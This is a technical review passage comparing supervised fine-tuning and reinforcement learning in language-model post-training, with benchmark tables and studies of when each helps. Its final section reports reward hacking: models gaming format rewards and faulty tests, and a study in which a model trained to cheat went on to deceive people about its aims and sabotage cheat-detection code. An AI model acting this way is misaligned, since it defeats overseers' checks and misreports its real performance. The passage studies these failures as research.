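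RL had a larger role in Olmo 3. The next table compares two 32-billion-parameter models. Think writes long reasoning before it answers, while Instruct is meant to answer quickly. The developers later extended Think's RL from 750 to 2,300 steps.

| Test | Think: SFT | DPO | RL | Longer RL | Instruct: SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
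| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| Precise instructions (IFBench) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| Little-known facts (PopQA) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

RL improved scores most on tasks where a program could check the answers and earlier stages had left room for improvement. Knowledge scores barely changed, as expected if RL can only reward facts that the model already produces. In chat, RL undid earlier progress, and the 9.5 points that Think had gained on AlpacaEval from DPO were gone by the end of the longer RL run.

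Instruct's jump in mathematics may partly be a recovery of ability lost during SFT. SFT for the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint and used examples without reasoning. That checkpoint scored 57.6 on AIME 2025, and the score fell to 7.2 after the extra SFT. DPO then raised it to 20.4 and RL to 32.5, still far below the checkpoint's score.

*Olmo 3* also includes two comparisons that give more evidence about causes. One tested the same answers as demonstrations for SFT and as the preferred answers in DPO. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 70.3 on ten tests after SFT. More SFT, on answers from Qwen3-32B, lowered the average to 64.5. When the developers instead paired those answers with worse ones from a tiny Qwen3 model and ran DPO, the average rose to 72.9.

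The developers suspect that the new answers were weaker than those the model had already trained on. The new answers were hardly too weak for the model, since Qwen3-32B scores 83.2 on the same tests. A lower learning rate might have made the extra SFT less harmful, but the result fits the theory that a comparison carries information a single example lacks. Nobody had to judge the individual pairs, because the developers assumed the larger model's answer was better.

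The other comparison added DPO and RL separately and together.

| Training of the 7B Think model | Average on ten tests |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT and DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT and RL | 71.9 |
| SFT, DPO and RL | 74.1 |

RL added 1.8 points without DPO and 1.4 points with it, so DPO and RL mostly contributed different improvements. These are single runs, so the difference between 1.8 and 1.4 could easily be noise.

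### Large and small gains in 2026

Newer reports show how much the value of RL depends on what SFT was for. In *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026), SFT taught models to reason by writing programs. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 62.9% before SFT, when prompted to use tools, and 48.1% after it. The developers had expected this drop because they used SFT only to teach the format. RL then raised the average to 78.0%, above the 64.7% of the much larger model that had written the SFT examples.

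The opposite happened in *WaferSAGE* (2026), which trained a model to analyse defects in the silicon wafers used to make chips. SFT raised the score given by a language-model judge from about 4.0 to 6.484, and RL then raised it to 6.493. RL also raised a separate rule-based score from 0.403 to 0.449, but on this narrow task, most of the improvement measured by the judge came from the demonstrations.

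Other developers alternate between the two methods. *Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-billion-parameter model built only for mathematics. After distillation on millions of filtered solutions, the model went through alternating stages of SFT and RL, each aimed at whatever it still did badly. The finished model scored 94.0% on AIME 2026. It would be hard to determine how much each method contributed, because the material chosen for each stage depended on the results of earlier ones.

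*How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) tested how best to divide a fixed amount of training between SFT and RL, using a small Qwen3 model and questions about DNA. Every model trained for eight passes over the data in total.

| Passes of SFT | Passes of RL | Accuracy on familiar kinds of question | Accuracy on new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 84.2% | 61.8% |
| 1 | 7 | 89.9% | 74.6% |
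| 2 | 6 | 93.7% | 75.2% |
| 3 | 5 | 92.9% | 78.1% |
| 6 | 2 | 84.3% | 70.1% |
| 8 | 0 | 89.1% | 71.3% |

A short period of SFT followed by a longer period of RL worked best. RL alone did worst on new kinds of questions, and six passes of SFT followed by two of RL did no better than SFT throughout. Each pass of RL also takes more compute than a pass of SFT, because the model has to generate its answers during RL.

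An experiment on RNA in the same paper tested whether SFT had stopped too early. Doubling SFT from 16 passes to 32 left accuracy on new kinds of question at 56.4%. Starting RL from the best SFT model raised it to 72.9%. More passes over the same examples could not have replaced RL here, though more varied examples might have.

### An agent with nothing to grade

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes RL on one or a few GPUs, including the runs that failed. One project trained an agent to answer questions using a search engine. At first its search queries were malformed, so every attempt failed the format check and got the same reward, which gave GRPO no signal to learn from.

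A short round of SFT on a few hundred well-formed examples solved the problem. With the same reward, some attempts now passed and others failed, so the agent could begin to learn from RL. The demonstrations had to make the agent's attempts good enough to grade, but they did not have to show the best search strategy.

However, a reward stuck at zero doesn't always mean the model needs SFT. Verma's first run got zero reward for 156 steps because the task was far too hard, and switching to an easier task fixed this. In another run, on the arithmetic game Countdown, a limit of 256 tokens cut off every answer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the reward eventually reached 2.96 out of about 3. Verma recommends using SFT when a model can't yet produce attempts that a program can grade, and skipping it when the attempts already vary in quality.

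The amount of SFT before RL varies widely. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), on a model for operations research, used only 1,410 checked demonstrations to make useful attempts more likely during RL, and 405 of them came from problems the starting model had never solved. *Rufus-Air* trained on 27 billion tokens of answers, and its developers credit SFT with much of the model's ability.

More SFT before RL does not always help. Yu and colleagues report that, in models that process images, SFT helped later RL mainly when the starting model was weak and could do harm when it was strong. Some combinations of SFT and RL did worse than RL alone. R1-Zero, the reasoning model trained without SFT, also started from a strong model. Other work in the survey found that early SFT checkpoints were better starting points for RL than later ones, which fits the evidence that repeated passes over the training data make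 a model's answers less varied.

A model's score after SFT is a poor guide to its score after RL. *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* (2026) compared five ways of using data without written reasoning to prepare a model for RL. The model with the lowest accuracy before RL, 27.5%, had the highest afterward, 61.1%. The other four started between 45.9% and 48.8%, and RL improved them by at most 10.3 points.

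Models with similar scores after SFT can also benefit differently from RL. In *Select and Improve*, three models did about equally well after SFT on arithmetic problems with two to five steps. One had trained on examples of forward reasoning, one on backward reasoning, and one on a mixture of both. After RL on problems with six to nine steps, only the model trained on the mixture solved nearly all of them.

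### A baseline weakened by software

Some researchers have tried to avoid having to decide when to stop SFT, and instead mix it with RL. Jiang and colleagues describe some methods that give the model the start of an expert's solution and let it continue, and others that switch to SFT on problems where the model does badly. Many papers reported that such methods beat SFT followed by RL.

*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) traced much of this apparent advantage to two software bugs. To save memory, training programs split a batch of examples into smaller parts and add up their gradients before updating the model. In one common setup of DeepSpeed, a library that several SFT programs rely on, only the gradient from the first part reached the optimiser, so the rest of the examples had no effect on the update. The bug dated from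 September 2024.

The other bug was in how programs averaged the loss. They averaged within each part of a batch and then averaged the results, instead of averaging over all the tokens. If one part has 100 answer tokens and another has 900, each token in the smaller part counts nine times as much as each token in the larger one.

Limozin and colleagues fixed the bugs one at a time and ran SFT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the same data.

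| SFT software | Average on six tests |
|---|---|
| With both bugs | 48.3 |
| Averaging fixed | 49.1 |
| Optimiser fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |

The mixed methods ran on different software, so the optimiser bug weakened only the SFT models they were compared with. In a corrected comparison on mathematics, SFT alone averaged 52.2, SFT followed by RL reached 57.0, and the best published mixed method scored 53.2. That method's own SFT baseline had used poor settings, including a learning rate ten times lower.

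The difference was much larger with Llama-3.1-8B, which was pretrained on less mathematics. SFT followed by RL averaged 43.7, compared with 21.5 for the best mixed method. After SFT, the Llama model earned about 60% of the possible reward from the start of RL, while the mixed methods started near zero. As with Verma's search agent, training on demonstrations first helped the model produce outputs that RL could reward.

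Mixing still has some support, since one mixed method scored 62.5 with the Qwen model on three tests outside mathematics, compared with 59.9 for the corrected sequence. But the bugs show how easily an error in one group's tools can be mistaken for a limit of SFT, especially when many papers copy the same setup.

### What happens when the check is wrong

A model trained with RL learns to give whatever answers pass the check, including ones that exploit flaws in the check. Verma warns against giving a separate reward for putting an answer in the right format. A model that can't solve the problems can still get this reward, so its total reward can rise while its accuracy stays near zero. Rewarding the format only when the answer is correct prevents this.

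The search agent failed more gradually. Its reward measured how many words its answer shared with the correct one. This reward stayed at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

The checks in large pipelines have faults too. For some of its programming problems, *Olmo 3* used models to write both the solution and the tests. It kept a problem if the solution passed more than 80% of the tests, then deleted the tests it failed. If the solution was wrong in an unusual case, the deleted tests may have included the one that could catch the error.

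The team also found that using RL to train only on precise instructions raised scores on a test of such instructions but made ordinary chat answers worse. Mixing in other tasks, some scored by a language-model judge, largely prevented the decline in chat answers. The mixed run earned less reward on each kind of task than runs trained only on that task, but it did as well or better on the tests.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model, the large model's score roughly followed

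choosing the best of many samples: d(α − βd)

RL: d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to each experiment. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the first curve peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and returns to zero when d is 5. Larger reward models allowed more real improvement, but did not remove the eventual decline. Sampling without any RL also produced it, so the cause is optimisation against a faulty score, whatever the method.

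In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic gave a model text that described ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with RL on tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in unrelated situations, for example by deceiving people about its aims and sabotaging code meant to detect cheating. When the training prompts said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. Because the researchers supplied the cheating methods, the study is better evidence of what can follow from cheating than of how often models discover it.

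The formula for the best policy under a drift penalty suggests that cheating is most likely to take over on tasks where honest answers rarely pass. Suppose that a model cheats in one answer in 1,000, that cheating always passes the test, and that β is 0.1. If 20% of honest answers pass, training raises the probability of cheating and of passing honestly by the same factor, and only about 0.5% of the trained model's answers cheat. If no honest answer passes, cheating rises to 96%. The hardest tasks, where exploration would be most valuable, therefore need the most reliable checks.

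SFT trains a model to copy any faults in its examples, so it does not avoid the problem. A model that perfectly imitates a dataset in which one answer in 1,000 is a cheat will cheat at the same rate. If the developer chose the examples using the same faulty test, every example for a very hard problem may be a cheat, and SFT will then teach the model to cheat on that problem without any RL.

Training examples can also have faults that no test checks for. Before SFT, *Olmo 3* removed answers in which the teacher models named other developers, repeated themselves excessively or reflected Chinese political values in their reasoning. Even correct answers can have unwanted effects. For example, SFT on long mathematical reasoning made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. A developer can at least inspect a fixed dataset before training on it. During RL, the model keeps producing new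 answers, and a fault in the check may matter only once the model produces an answer that exploits it.
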